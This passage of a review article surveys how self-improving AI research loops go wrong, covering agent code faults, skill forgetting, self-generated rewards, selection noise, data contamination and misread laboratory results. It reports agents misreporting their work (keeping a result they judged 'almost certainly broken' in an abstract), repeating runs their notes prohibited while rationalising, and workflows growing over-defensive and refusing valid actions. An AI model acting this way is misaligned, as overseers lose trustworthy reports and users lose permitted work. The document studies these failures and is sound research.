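An early bug made the slower system run 70 million text encodings on a single processor for more than ten hours. The team then added a second agent to repair each script before it ran. On its first use, this agent corrected 14 hidden faults in one script. Most would have wasted memory or computing time, but two were in the code that evaluated the model or combined its scores. Such faults can produce a plausible but wrong number without an error message.

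Both systems still beat the versions that engineers had tuned by hand. In the slower one, the six recommendations included the customer's next purchase in 6.90% of cases on the best test date, up from 3.79%, and in 6.18% on average over 11 dates. An agent can therefore make real progress while accumulating faults, which is one reason the faults are easy to overlook.

### When new skills push out old ones

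An agent can also get worse without storing anything false. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (May 2026), Yu, Yuan and colleagues tested whether agents lose old abilities as they adapt to new tasks through changes to their workflows, skills, model weights or memory.

Let R be whatever the agent changes, and let L_old(R) be its average loss on tasks it could already do. Ability erodes when an update raises L_old. If R was already about as good as possible for the old tasks, a small change Δ raises their loss by approximately

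½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where the matrix H describes how sharply old performance worsens in each direction. Suppose two settings have curvatures of 10 and 0.1. Moving the first by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the old loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.002. The harm therefore depends on which setting moves as well as how far.

The proposed remedy is to choose the update that minimises

L_new(R) + λΩ(R, R_before),

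where Ω measures how much the update disturbs what the old tasks relied on, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that. The calculus applies directly to model weights. A list of skills or a prompt has no curvature, so for those the formula is only an analogy and the case for the remedy rests on the experiments.

| What changed | How old ability suffered | Old tasks, ordinary updates | Old tasks, with the remedy |
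|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Added checks rejected valid actions | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills (algebra, GPT-4o mini) | New skills displaced general ones | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights (anatomy, Qwen3-0.6B) | Training on new subjects overwrote old ones | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Memory (average of six tests) | New notes displaced or competed with old ones | 81.6% | 83.3% |

The skill library could hold a limited number of reusable methods for solving mathematics problems. The agent worked through algebra, then geometry, then number theory. When the library was full, the agent deleted the skills it had used least. It rarely used the general methods during number theory, so specialised ones replaced them, and its performance on algebra fell.

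A research loop could lose a good extraction routine in the same way. If it spent a month reading ceramics papers, its routine for polymer tables would be the least used, and the agent would no longer have it when the next polymer paper came up. The remedy merges related skills to free space and protects skills with a good record. It raised scores by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points across both models and all three subjects.

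Workflows got worse as they accumulated validation steps. Yu and colleagues started with a workflow built for simple customer-service requests and had a language model rewrite it after failures on complex ones. Many rewrites added a validation step. Each step made sense for the failure that prompted it, since a malformed intermediate result can ruin a long task. But together the steps made the workflow over-defensive, so it rejected valid but slightly unusual actions, switched to cautious fallbacks, and ended tasks it could still have completed.

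The remedy was to restate the original workflow's goals, output rules and precautions for the rewriting model. It also helped with the complex tasks, raising the average success rate from 23.9% to 33.4%. On the simple tasks, the percentages imply that the improved workflow solved 35 of 68 tasks, compared with 27, a gain of only eight tasks even though the percentage increase looks large. With GPT-5 nano doing the rewriting, the gain was about five tasks.

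These workflow scores compare two ways of updating, so they measure how much the remedy helps, not how much ability the agents lost. For memory, the team also tested the agents before the new tasks began. Accuracy on old tasks fell from 83.9% to 81.6% with ordinary updates and to 83.3% with the remedy, which protects notes that have repeatedly proved useful. The losses are small, but they came from a single change of subject, and a research loop may go through many.

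### Corrections that do not hold

Writing corrections down where the agent will read them is sensible, but it doesn't always stop the agent from repeating an error. In Amazon's faster system, a researcher maintained a file of instructions and findings between series of experiments. The file included a finding that 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, caused overfitting, and an instruction not to test that setting again. The agent still tested it at least six times over several series. It tended to justify such repeats by saying that circumstances had changed.

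In the slower system, the agent put the same prohibited file operation back into its code six times in four experiments. Chandran and colleagues attribute such repeats to limited context, the lack of a lasting record of failures and the model's tendency to rationalise. Lasting notes reduced these repeats but didn't eliminate them. Repeating recorded failures was one of five problems the team identified.

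| Problem | Slower system (60+ experiments) | Faster system (150+ experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, timeouts and similar faults | 18% of experiments | 37% in the worst series |
| Repeating recorded failures | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Small changes to an exhausted idea | 5 or more experiments | 5 or more experiments |
| Ignoring what an experiment costs | Hours of computing lost per crash | 10 experiments on one unproductive idea |
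| Pursuing a flawed measure of success | Not applicable, one measure only | No series met all three criteria |

In the worst series, 11 consecutive experiments failed because the evaluation program could not process so many items within its ten-minute limit. The agent kept submitting these experiments until a person stepped in. All these figures come from one company and one kind of product, and the team counted the problems in different units, so the rows don't show which problem was most common.

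The agents in the refund experiments followed bad memories, while Amazon's agent ignored good notes. Both could happen because the memory is only text in the model's prompt, which influences what the model does next but can't force or prevent anything. A ban written into the program that launches experiments would have stopped the 100-epoch runs every time.

Within a single run, too, agents can recognise a problem without acting on it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, published in August 2026, sorts the failures in 800 research runs into 45 patterns. The runs used eight combinations of language model and agent software, with Claude Opus 4.8 among the models. A judging agent examined the code, data and logs as well as the final reports and recorded 12,712 failures, about 16 per run.

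In the most common pattern, seen in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw when reviewing its own work but left it in the final report. One agent reported that a simple model of energy use in buildings had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its review, the agent wrote that the neural network was "almost certainly broken" and that the headline result was uninterpretable. Retraining the network or adding a simpler comparison would have taken a single line, but the agent did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract. A loop that stored only the abstract would keep the claim without the warning.

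In 69.0% of runs, the agent validated its work circularly or relied on a shortcut, for example by testing a model on data the model had generated. Once stored, such a result looks as if it has passed a test.

The taxonomy also has a pattern for small early errors that compound into complete failure. These cascades make up at most about 4% of all failures, because their pattern is one of seven engineering patterns that together account for 7.9%, and another of the seven is more common. That figure probably understates how often early mistakes spread, because the judge also filed many of them under their original cause. At the planning stage, the agent chose a measure of success that did not fit the research question in 68.1% of runs and designed an experiment that did not test its hypothesis in 52.5%.

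In one run, an agent cited a normal range of 10 to 100 picomolar for free zinc in cells but set its simulation's baseline at 0.46 picomolar. This made every increase it reported for cancer cells, including one of 1,300-fold, 20 to 200 times too large. The taxonomy uses this run as an example of unchecked data and units, even though the bad baseline distorted the whole conclusion.

The judge's labels agreed well with human experts' labels on 50 runs, with a κ of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was weaker for patterns that depend on judging the agent's reasoning, including the unfixed flaws, so the 82.5% figure is less certain than it looks.

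### Removing the only tool that works

If stored tools can be faulty, an obvious remedy is to drop the ones that keep failing. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyAct*, built an agent that does this automatically. For each task, it ranks the available tools by relevance and shows the language model only the best matches. It multiplies each tool's relevance by a reliability score,

r = r_base(R) − δ(C),

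which it keeps between a minimum r_min and 1. R is the tool's recent success rate and C is its current number of consecutive failures. The base score is 1 while R is above a threshold and falls steadily towards r_min below it, and δ adds a penalty after several failures in a row. New tools start at 1 until they have been through enough calls to judge.

On a benchmark of 95 everyday tasks with 527 tools, the method raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 75% to 94% and DeepSeek-V3's from 58% to 85%. For one query, a web search tool that had failed on all 38 calls dropped from first place to 18th. The agent showed the model only the top 15 tools, so the model used working news sources instead.

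But with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, the agent failed some tasks it had previously solved. Xu and colleagues think this probably happened because the system demoted unreliable tools that had no substitute. If a tool that works one time in five is the only one for the job, removing it lowers the chance of success from 20% to zero.

The minimum score is meant to let a tool recover, but recovery requires successful calls. Suppose a tool has a relevance of 0.9 and its reliability falls to 0.2, which gives it a combined score of 0.18. If 15 other tools score higher, the tool isn't shown to the model. Even if its developer repairs it the next day, its record can't improve until it ranks high enough on another query for the model to call it.

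When a research loop stops using an unreliable tool, the resulting loss of data could be hard to detect. Suppose only one converter can read scanned papers from before 1990, and it fails on most of them. If the loop stops using it, the database gains no more measurements from those papers, but no wrong records appear and the error rate may even fall.

The score also can't be used to identify the kind of tool that does the most damage to data. AnyAct counts a call as successful if the tool reports that it ran without error. A converter that labels kelvins as degrees Celsius runs without error every time, so its reliability stays at 1.

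## How the loop's own score can approve a bad change

Any loop that selects changes automatically depends on a score, such as the one AnyAct uses to rate its tools. The loop computes the score with and without a change to a prompt, model or dataset, and keeps the higher-scoring version.

The loop's own score can mislead because the loop uses it so often that some changes score well by luck, or because it contains the same mistakes as the system it measures. A larger test set reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct the shared mistakes.

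### Luck from reusing one test

Suppose a loop checks a classifier on 100 molecules and tries 100 edits, none of which makes the classifier better or worse overall. Each edit changes the answers for ten molecules, and each changed answer is as likely to fix a mistake as to introduce one. A typical edit then raises or lowers the score by about three points (√10 molecules out of 100), but the best of the 100 edits will raise it by seven or eight. On new molecules, that edit's gain would average zero. This is the optimiser's curse, applied to edits instead of polymers. With 1,000 molecules, and edits that again change a tenth of the answers, the best edit's gain shrinks to about 2.5 points.

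*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that a group at Carnegie Mellon University ran on three tasks in training small neural networks. The loop kept 45 improvements from 1,197 trials. A program that the agents could not change computed every score, so no agent could win by printing a false number. But the paper reports its gains on the same scores that the loop used to select changes. A rise from 0.162 to 0.224 on a language benchmark is probably too large to be mostly luck, though luck could account for part of a 0.81% improvement after 900 trials.

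### Thirty-six molecular properties and one final test

*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, added the missing test. The group had agents improve a program that predicts properties of drug-like molecules, such as solubility or toxicity. The program describes each molecule with 2,563 numbers and feeds them to gradient-boosted trees. It was already hard to beat. The 36 properties came from three public collections, with 22 from TDC, ten from MoleculeNet and four from Polaris.

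In each search, the agents could change only one of three things: the features (the numbers that describe a molecule), the model code, or the training data, which they could extend with published measurements. Before each trial, the software restored all the other files, so the team knew which kind of change had produced a gain. The agents had about 100 trials for each kind of change on TDC and about 30 on the other two collections.

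The score for each property was the relative improvement over the starting program,

(s − b)/|b|,

where s is the new result and b the old one, with the sign reversed for measures on which lower is better. A gain of 0.041 therefore means 4.1% better. The loop averaged this over a collection and kept the version with the highest average on validation molecules. When a search had ended, the team froze the chosen version, retrained it and scored it once on test molecules whose answers the agents had never seen. Ning and colleagues call this step held-out certification.

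| Collection | What the agents changed | Validation gain | Gain on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC | Features | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| TDC | Model code | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| TDC | Data | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| MoleculeNet | Features | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| MoleculeNet | Model code | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| MoleculeNet | Data | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Polaris | Features | 0.028 | −0.014 |
| Polaris | Model code | 0.066 | 0.042 |
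| Polaris | Data | 0.022 | −0.019 |

The validation gains were a poor guide to which changes would hold up on the hidden answers. The second-largest gain, 0.041, almost vanished there, while a smaller one, 0.018, grew. The loop still found real improvements. When the team used validation scores to choose the best kind of change for each property, 21 properties improved on the hidden answers, 12 got worse and three kept the starting program. On Polaris, the agents gained 0.042, while a standard program for automatic model tuning gained no more than 0.010 from the same number of trials.

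Ning and colleagues attribute the lost 0.041 to selection noise: the loop took the best of 100 trials on small validation sets. Their results for single properties fit that explanation well. For 13 of the TDC properties, the validation score favoured a change to the model code. Sorted by the amount of training data, those 13 look like this:

| Training molecules | Properties | Average validation gain | Average gain on hidden answers |
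|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,300 | 6 | 0.078 | −0.038 |
| More than 1,700 | 7 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

The gains carried over in full when data was plentiful, but when it was scarce they looked more than twice as large and all six turned into losses. Noise alone would produce an average near zero, not a loss, but two properties account for about three quarters of the total loss. One of them, a measure of how well drugs pass through a layer of gut cells, went from a gain of 0.131 to a loss of 0.090.

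Taking the best of many trials explains another of the group's results less well. The group also scored earlier versions from the TDC model search on the hidden answers. The first of the seven versions had a validation gain of 0.021 and a test gain of −0.014, and the last had gains of 0.035 and 0.002. The gap between the validation and test gains stayed between 0.033 and 0.036 throughout, but it should have widened if it came from taking the best of ever more trials. After the first version, both gains rose by about the same amount, so the later changes seem to have been real improvements. An early change may have suited the validation molecules but not the test molecules. Repeating the search with several different divisions of the data would help to distinguish between the explanations.

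### A filter for outside data

Agents that may import data can also import the test answers without meaning to, because public databases copy from one another. In the molecular study, a filter that the agents could not edit checked each file in three steps:

- It removed every molecule that already appeared in the training, validation or test set, after stripping away salts and charges so that different forms of one compound would match.
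- It rejected the whole file if more than 5% of the test molecules for that property were in it, since so much overlap suggests a common source.
- It removed near-duplicates, meaning molecules with a similarity of at least 0.9 to any test molecule, on a scale where 1 means that the two have the same structural fragments.

The second rule rejected three proposed sources. A database of drug measurements in humans contained 88% of the test molecules for half-life and 89% of those for how widely a drug spreads through the body. A collection of mutagenicity results contained 64% of the test molecules for that property. Training on these files would have produced large, false gains. Eighteen other sources passed and added 1,666 training rows.

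Developers can also discover contamination only after a loop has moved on. *ABot-ER* (October 2026), a paper on a loop that improves both a robot-reasoning model and its training data, leaves the third round out of a comparison because contamination had affected that round's planning score. The developers went back to the original pretrained model and trained it on cleaned data to produce the model they released.

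Some of the data that passed the molecular filter was very useful, improving scores by 0.17 for predicting which drugs the liver enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down and by 0.08 for predicting half-life. On Polaris, however, filtered data raised the validation score by 0.022 and lowered the test score by 0.019. The filter compares only molecular structures, so it doesn't detect when laboratories measured a property in different ways. The ChEMBL comparisons showed that different assays of one property can disagree widely.

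Ning and colleagues think the added Polaris data came from assays unlike those behind the test. That explains the loss on the test but not the gain on validation, because the test and validation molecules come from the same Polaris dataset. With four properties and about 30 trials, luck probably helped the loop choose data that suited the validation molecules.

### One final test or a reusable one

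A final test is unbiased only the first time a team uses it. If the team sees a poor result, changes the loop and tests again on the same molecules, those molecules have become a second validation set. A loop that runs for years would need new hidden data for every certification, and for many materials little data can be set aside.

Ning and colleagues mention an alternative from adaptive data analysis, the study of what goes wrong when earlier results guide later analyses of the same data. Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). The researcher can use the held-out data only through a program, which compares each proposed model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the scores are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the held-out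 score with a little random noise added.

With a threshold of about three points, for example, the loop receives a score of 84% for a model that scores 84% in training and 83% on the held-out data. For a model that scores 90% and 83%, it receives something near 83%, which shows that the gain was not real. Each such correction counts toward a fixed limit, so a loop that seldom overfits can check the held-out data many more times than one that overfits constantly. Noise and thresholds also hide small improvements unless the held-out set is large, so a gain of 0.013 on a few hundred molecules would probably be invisible.

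Both methods assume that the hidden answers are right, so neither protects against an extraction mistake that is also in the held-out records.

### Why self-judgement rewards confident mistakes

Shared mistakes are hardest to avoid when a model supplies both the answers and the grades. In reinforcement learning, a language model tries a problem several times, a program rewards some of the attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. If nobody knows the right answer, the program can reward whichever answer the model gives most often. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses this method in a training loop, because the majority answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt.

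Suppose the extractor reads an unlabelled temperature column ten times. It decides on degrees Celsius six times, on kelvins (the correct answer) three times, and on Fahrenheit once. The majority rule rewards the six wrong readings and withholds the reward from the three correct ones, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, give the general formula. When the majority answer is wrong, the share of wrong rewards is

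p(majority answer) + p(correct answer).

When the majority answer is right, the share is zero. Feedback is therefore completely accurate when the model is confidently right and least accurate when it is confidently wrong. If all ten readings wrongly agree on Celsius, the score is perfect, and training doesn't correct the mistake because these methods learn only from differences between attempts. A model that answered "0" to every question would also get a perfect score.

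He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how quickly a majority answer comes to dominate. In an idealised round of training, its odds grow by a constant factor, whether the answer is right or wrong. The factor depends on how tightly the procedure holds the model to its previous version. If the factor is 2, an answer with a 60% share rises to 75% after one round, 86% after two and 92% after three.

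They then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as rewards based on the true answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team tried five kinds of self-generated reward with many settings. Performance eventually fell in nearly all of them, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 training steps. In a separate test, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, and for 22 of them it only became more confident in its initial answer. One reward, which multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, favoured very short answers, and two based on average uncertainty led the model to repeat itself.

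The kind of error matters as well as the number. Tan and colleagues deliberately corrupted the rewards of a small model learning arithmetic. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, and models that judge their own answers drift towards rewarding wrong ones. Having several models vote raised performance by 6.2% over the best single-model method, but this was still 3.6% short of training on true answers. Voting also depends on the models making different mistakes.

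Reward can also rise while a model learns little, even when the training answers are correct. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on eight mathematics problems with correct answers. A Llama model came close to its highest training reward by step 55 and gained 10.8 points on a separate test. A Qwen model with extra mathematical training took 302 steps to get close to its own highest reward and gained 29.7 points. The models that got there quickly often gave correct answers with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that they had memorised the problems.

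The newest evidence is more favourable to self-generated labels. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared how majority votes and true answers would change five models. Training adds up small adjustments from a whole batch of problems. In a batch of 64 or more, a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when many of them push the model the same way. Unrelated errors grow in proportion to √B, where B is the number of problems in the batch, while the useful signal grows in proportion to B. A batch 100 times larger therefore makes these errors ten times smaller relative to the signal. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch does not make them relatively smaller.

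The errors on the mathematics problems in this study were unrelated. The average adjustments from votes and from true answers pointed in the same direction, within measurement accuracy. Flipping 30% of the true labels at random left that direction unchanged, but flipping the same share by a single rule based on answer length destroyed it.

This is the difference between random and systematic errors, and the kelvin mistake is systematic. Wilson and colleagues also examined single training steps, and the model trained on true answers still performed better. They expect self-generated labels to fail on widely held misconceptions, and on problems that training revisits until the errors accumulate. Errors may have accumulated this way in the longer runs of He and colleagues.

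### Asking a model to correct itself

A loop can let a model judge its own work without any training, by asking it to look for errors in an answer and revise. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning this way, and sometimes made it worse. They tested models far weaker than those of late 2026. Practice has also changed since then, Chen and colleagues report in their survey of self-improving systems. Nearly all of the new systems they cover give the model something to check against, such as a program's output, a retrieved document or a solver. Some researchers now train models to revise, rewarding revisions that turn out to be correct. Unaided checking has some value when the requirement is explicit, such as a word limit.

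*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), which the survey cites as a measurement of how little unaided self-critique achieves, is weaker evidence than it may seem. The experiment had three small models revise their answers to arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks ten times. It measured how much the text changed between versions, on a scale where 0 means identical text. Of the 144 revision sequences, half had no outside information and half had one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third round. Without the check, the change between versions fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. With the check, the change was 28% larger just after it than just before.

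A model with a correct answer should stop changing it, so less rewriting is not necessarily a fault. Accuracy matters more, and on the arithmetic and coding tasks it stayed level or fell slightly without the outside check, but DeVilling reports this in a single sentence with no figures. The benefit of the check is also measured by the amount of rewriting, which new information would change whether or not the answer improved. All three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are also old, so the study provides little evidence about how well a current model would find its own errors.

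A stronger model is more likely to identify 373 °C as implausible for a common plastic, but for a new polymer it may have nothing to compare the value with.

### From proof checkers to self-confidence

The ranking of checks by Chen and colleagues has four levels, with the signals that are hardest to fool at the top.

| Signal | How it works | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A program verifies every step of a formal proof | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
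| Tests and benchmarks | A program runs the code or scores the answers | Faults that no test covers |
| Learned judge | A model grades the work | Mistakes the judge would also make, and work written to please it |
| Self-confidence | The model's own certainty or majority answer decides | Confident mistakes |

The signals lower in the table apply to more tasks, so a loop often has to use them. For example, a learned judge can grade a summary of a paper, which a proof checker can't do. One widely used comparison found that such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, and that they favoured longer answers and text they had generated themselves. Work on learned reward models found that if a system optimises hard enough against one, the true quality rises at first, then falls.

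A signal's place in the ranking depends on more than its type. Tests can be a weaker check than they seem when a model writes them for its own code, because the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as a pattern they noticed across many papers, not a measured law, and it has exceptions. They cite a study where models trained on real code tests improved and then collapsed in the same run, sometimes to a success rate near zero, so a reliable score doesn't guarantee stable training. Wilson and colleagues found the two lowest signals in reverse order on their mathematics problems. A learned reward model, which tends to prefer the same kind of response on every problem, guided training measurably worse than the majority vote did.

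### A loop that found a fault in its own score

An imperfect score can still be useful if the loop accounts for the score's limits. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that trained a small language model to answer graduate-level science questions and measured progress on 40 practice questions. The original model scored zero because it never wrote its answer in the required format. The trained version scored 67.5%. The practice score overestimated accuracy on the real test, but it helped reveal the formatting fault, which the training fixed.

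Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, report a much larger case at Amazon. Their system further trained a 30-billion-parameter language model for an NVIDIA logic puzzle competition. People wrote and checked the starting code, then left the system alone for four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight agents worked on separate copies of that code. One ran it as a baseline to measure noise, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent then summarised the results, and a further one rewrote the search plan under rules it could not edit. Only the plan and its record of findings carried over between rounds. The code was reset to the original each time, so a bad edit could not pass directly into later versions.

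The system had an internal score, which it computed itself, and the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's weakest area, and raised the internal score for them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. In a follow-up, the system gave those puzzles less weight in training, and its internal score for them fell while the leaderboard score did not. Weakness on equation puzzles was evidently not what limited the model's performance in the competition.

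Under the plan for round 4, the agents were to distrust a higher internal score unless the leaderboard confirmed it, and to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. The internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached 0.86. The leaderboard score placed the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, one point behind the leader.

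Shi and colleagues give the system a little too much credit when they present the change of plan as its discovery, and so do Chen and colleagues when they treat it as the first sign from real use that a loop can escape its own faulty signal. The system's fixed rules already named the leaderboard as the authority and required the planning agent to watch the gap between the two scores, so people had supplied both the outside signal and the instruction to trust it. Without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the system's greatest success. The system did work out which puzzles had inflated its internal score, and it changed its search accordingly.

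The final 0.86 is also less independent than the single hidden test in the molecular study. The paper calls it a held-out score, but the system read the leaderboard after every round and used it to plan the next, so 0.86 is strictly a validation score. With eight agents and four rounds, luck was less likely to inflate the score than in a search of 100 trials. Still, the last improvement was one point, and the system had found by round 2 that random variation between training runs could hide small gains. The result also comes from one campaign that nobody has repeated.

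## When experiments and code runs correct the loop, and when they do not

The competition leaderboard could correct Amazon's loop because the loop had no part in computing it. A laboratory measurement can correct a predictor for the same reason. A loop tests the candidates with the highest estimates, and overestimates are most common among these. In the earlier polymer example, one measurement of 110 °C lowered the estimate for the next member of the family from 318 to 226 °C. The correction works only if the loop reads the result correctly and adds the failure to its training data.

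### Six rounds of checked predictions

The largest demonstration is GNoME, a Google DeepMind search for stable crystals that Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of competing crystals with the same atoms has a lower energy. Its predictor estimated energies and filtered more than a billion candidates. The team then used density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, to calculate the energy of each crystal they selected. They added these energies to the training data and repeated the process for six rounds.

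| What the predictor received | Hit rate at the start | Hit rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed crystal structure | Under 6% | Over 80% |
| A chemical formula only | Under 3% | 33% |

The hit rate, the share of selected candidates that DFT found to be stable, rose steadily between these endpoints. At the start, more than 94 of every 100 structures that passed the filter failed the calculation. Without DFT, a loop could have stored all of them as stable crystals and trained on them. The training set also grew much larger, so the rise does not show how much of the gain came from correcting the predictor's errors on the candidates it selected and how much came from having more data of any kind.

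DFT is itself an approximation. When the team repeated the calculation with a more accurate version, 84% of the new crystals with two or three elements remained stable, compared with about 90% for an existing database. Experimenters had also independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

The calculations give each metal its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals two metals share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. Neither check resolves this problem. In 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California examined part of the database and found many entries with ordered metals that would probably be disordered in reality, according to The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading*. Google DeepMind told 404 Media, in *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI*, that it stood by all the paper's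 claims. If the predictor and the calculation both assume order, further rounds cannot remove that assumption, just as biased outside data leave a permanent bias in the simple recursion.

### Failures that never reach the data

DFT returns an energy for failed candidates as well as successful ones, but a laboratory may keep only its successes. If a loop tests 100 crystals at a hit rate of 6% and stores only the stable ones, it keeps six results and discards 94. Nothing in the stored data would then lower the next predictor's estimates for crystals like those 94, so the loop may test them again.

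In *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors*, Pogue, New and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor on a database of known superconductors, which are materials that carry current without resistance below a certain temperature. They tested some of its suggestions in the laboratory and fed both positive and negative results back into it over four cycles. From fewer than 100 compounds, they found one new superconductor, in the zirconium–indium–nickel system, and rediscovered five that were missing from the training data.

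The claim that this more than doubled the success rate rests on a comparison with an earlier search, in which several teams of experts made over 1,000 compounds and succeeded with about 3%. The comparison is loose because it counts rediscoveries and because human experts filtered each list of predictions before testing. Among other things, they favoured metals and easily modified materials, because superconductivity models tend to overrate insulators that cannot superconduct. The doubling therefore reflects the predictor, the feedback and the experts together.

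The experts also reduced the risk of recording false failures. If a furnace produces the wrong compound, a negative test doesn't show whether the intended one superconducts. Pogue and colleagues therefore favoured compounds that seemed easy to make and used X-rays to check what they had made. Even a correct negative result may hold only under the conditions of the test, so it is safer to record that no superconductivity was found under those conditions than to record that the material is not a superconductor. Several of the rediscovered materials superconduct only under pressure or after chemical modification. For ZrNi₂In, measurements published in 1999 showed no superconductivity, but members of the same group reported it at 9 K in 2004.

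### What the predictor never picks

Testing the favourites corrects overestimates far more reliably than underestimates. Suppose a polymer truly softens at 190 °C, but the predictor gives it 120 ± 15 °C. The current favourites have well-established values of about 160 °C. Under the upper confidence bound, the neglected polymer goes ahead of them only if

120 + 15κ > 160,

which requires κ to exceed 2.7. With κ = 1 the loop never tests it. If the predictor were more confident in its mistake, say ±5 °C, κ would have to exceed 8. Meanwhile the favourites keep coming out as predicted, so the loop's record looks excellent.

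A hit rate has the same limitation. GNoME's 80% covers only the crystals that passed the filter, so it doesn't show how many stable crystals the filter rejected. Testing a random sample of the rejects would help, but a small sample could still miss many stable crystals. If 100 random rejects all failed, the share of stable crystals among the rejects would probably be below 3%, but a billion rejects could still include up to 30 million of them.

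Chen and colleagues' review of active learning covers several less greedy strategies. One trains several models and tests the candidates for which their predictions differ most. This finds gaps in the data, but if all the models trained on the same kelvin mistake, their predictions would agree. Another strategy chooses candidates that represent the whole pool, which makes neglected families more likely to be tested but uses some experiments on candidates that look poor.

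The equipment also narrows the search. The magazine Chemistry World compares favoring chemistry that robots can handle easily to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is best there. A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, considered only targets expected to be stable in air and excluded sulfides because of handling concerns.

### How A-Lab read its own experiments

A-Lab is the best-documented case of software misreading real measurements inside a loop. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023) describes it as a closed loop that makes decisions "without human interference". That November, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

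People chose the targets from databases of calculated data. Models trained on 33,343 synthesis procedures from the literature suggested the first recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, so the pattern of peaks in the scan helps identify the compounds in the powder.

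Two programs interpreted each pattern. The first was a neural network trained on 200 simulated patterns for each compound that might be present. It ran 100 times, each time with a random half of certain connections switched off, and A-Lab used the most frequent answer. The second program calculated each compound's share by weight using Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed mixture until its calculated pattern agrees with the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the powder, A-Lab counted a success. Otherwise, a planning program used the result to choose another recipe.

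A-Lab also stored which pairs of ingredients had reacted and what they had formed. The planner used this database, which grew to 88 reactions, to skip recipes whose outcome it could infer. This cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%. A misread pattern could end a search too early, or add a false reaction to the database and rule out a recipe that would have worked.

The laboratory had no measured patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from calculated, ordered structures. The measurement came from outside the loop, but interpreting it relied on the assumption of order that it should have tested. Running the network 100 times gave little protection because every run depended on the same simulated training patterns.

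### The criticism and the correction

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results for 36 compounds classed as successes, including two that people had finished by hand. They found at least one problem with 35 of the compounds, and more than one with many of them.

| Problem | Compounds | What it calls into question |
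|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 | Interpretation |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Interpretation |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Interpretation and novelty |
| The identification is correct, but the compound is already known | 3 | Novelty |

Two examples show different ways to misinterpret experimental data. In Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, the predicted ordering of magnesium and nickel would raise one peak from 33% to 59% of the height of the strongest peak. The measured peak was much lower than predicted, but the software accepted the ordered structure anyway. In Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered and disordered versions give nearly the same pattern. Better software could not have distinguished them from that scan alone. Chemists had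 already described the disordered version in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, and they do not present their own fits as definitive.

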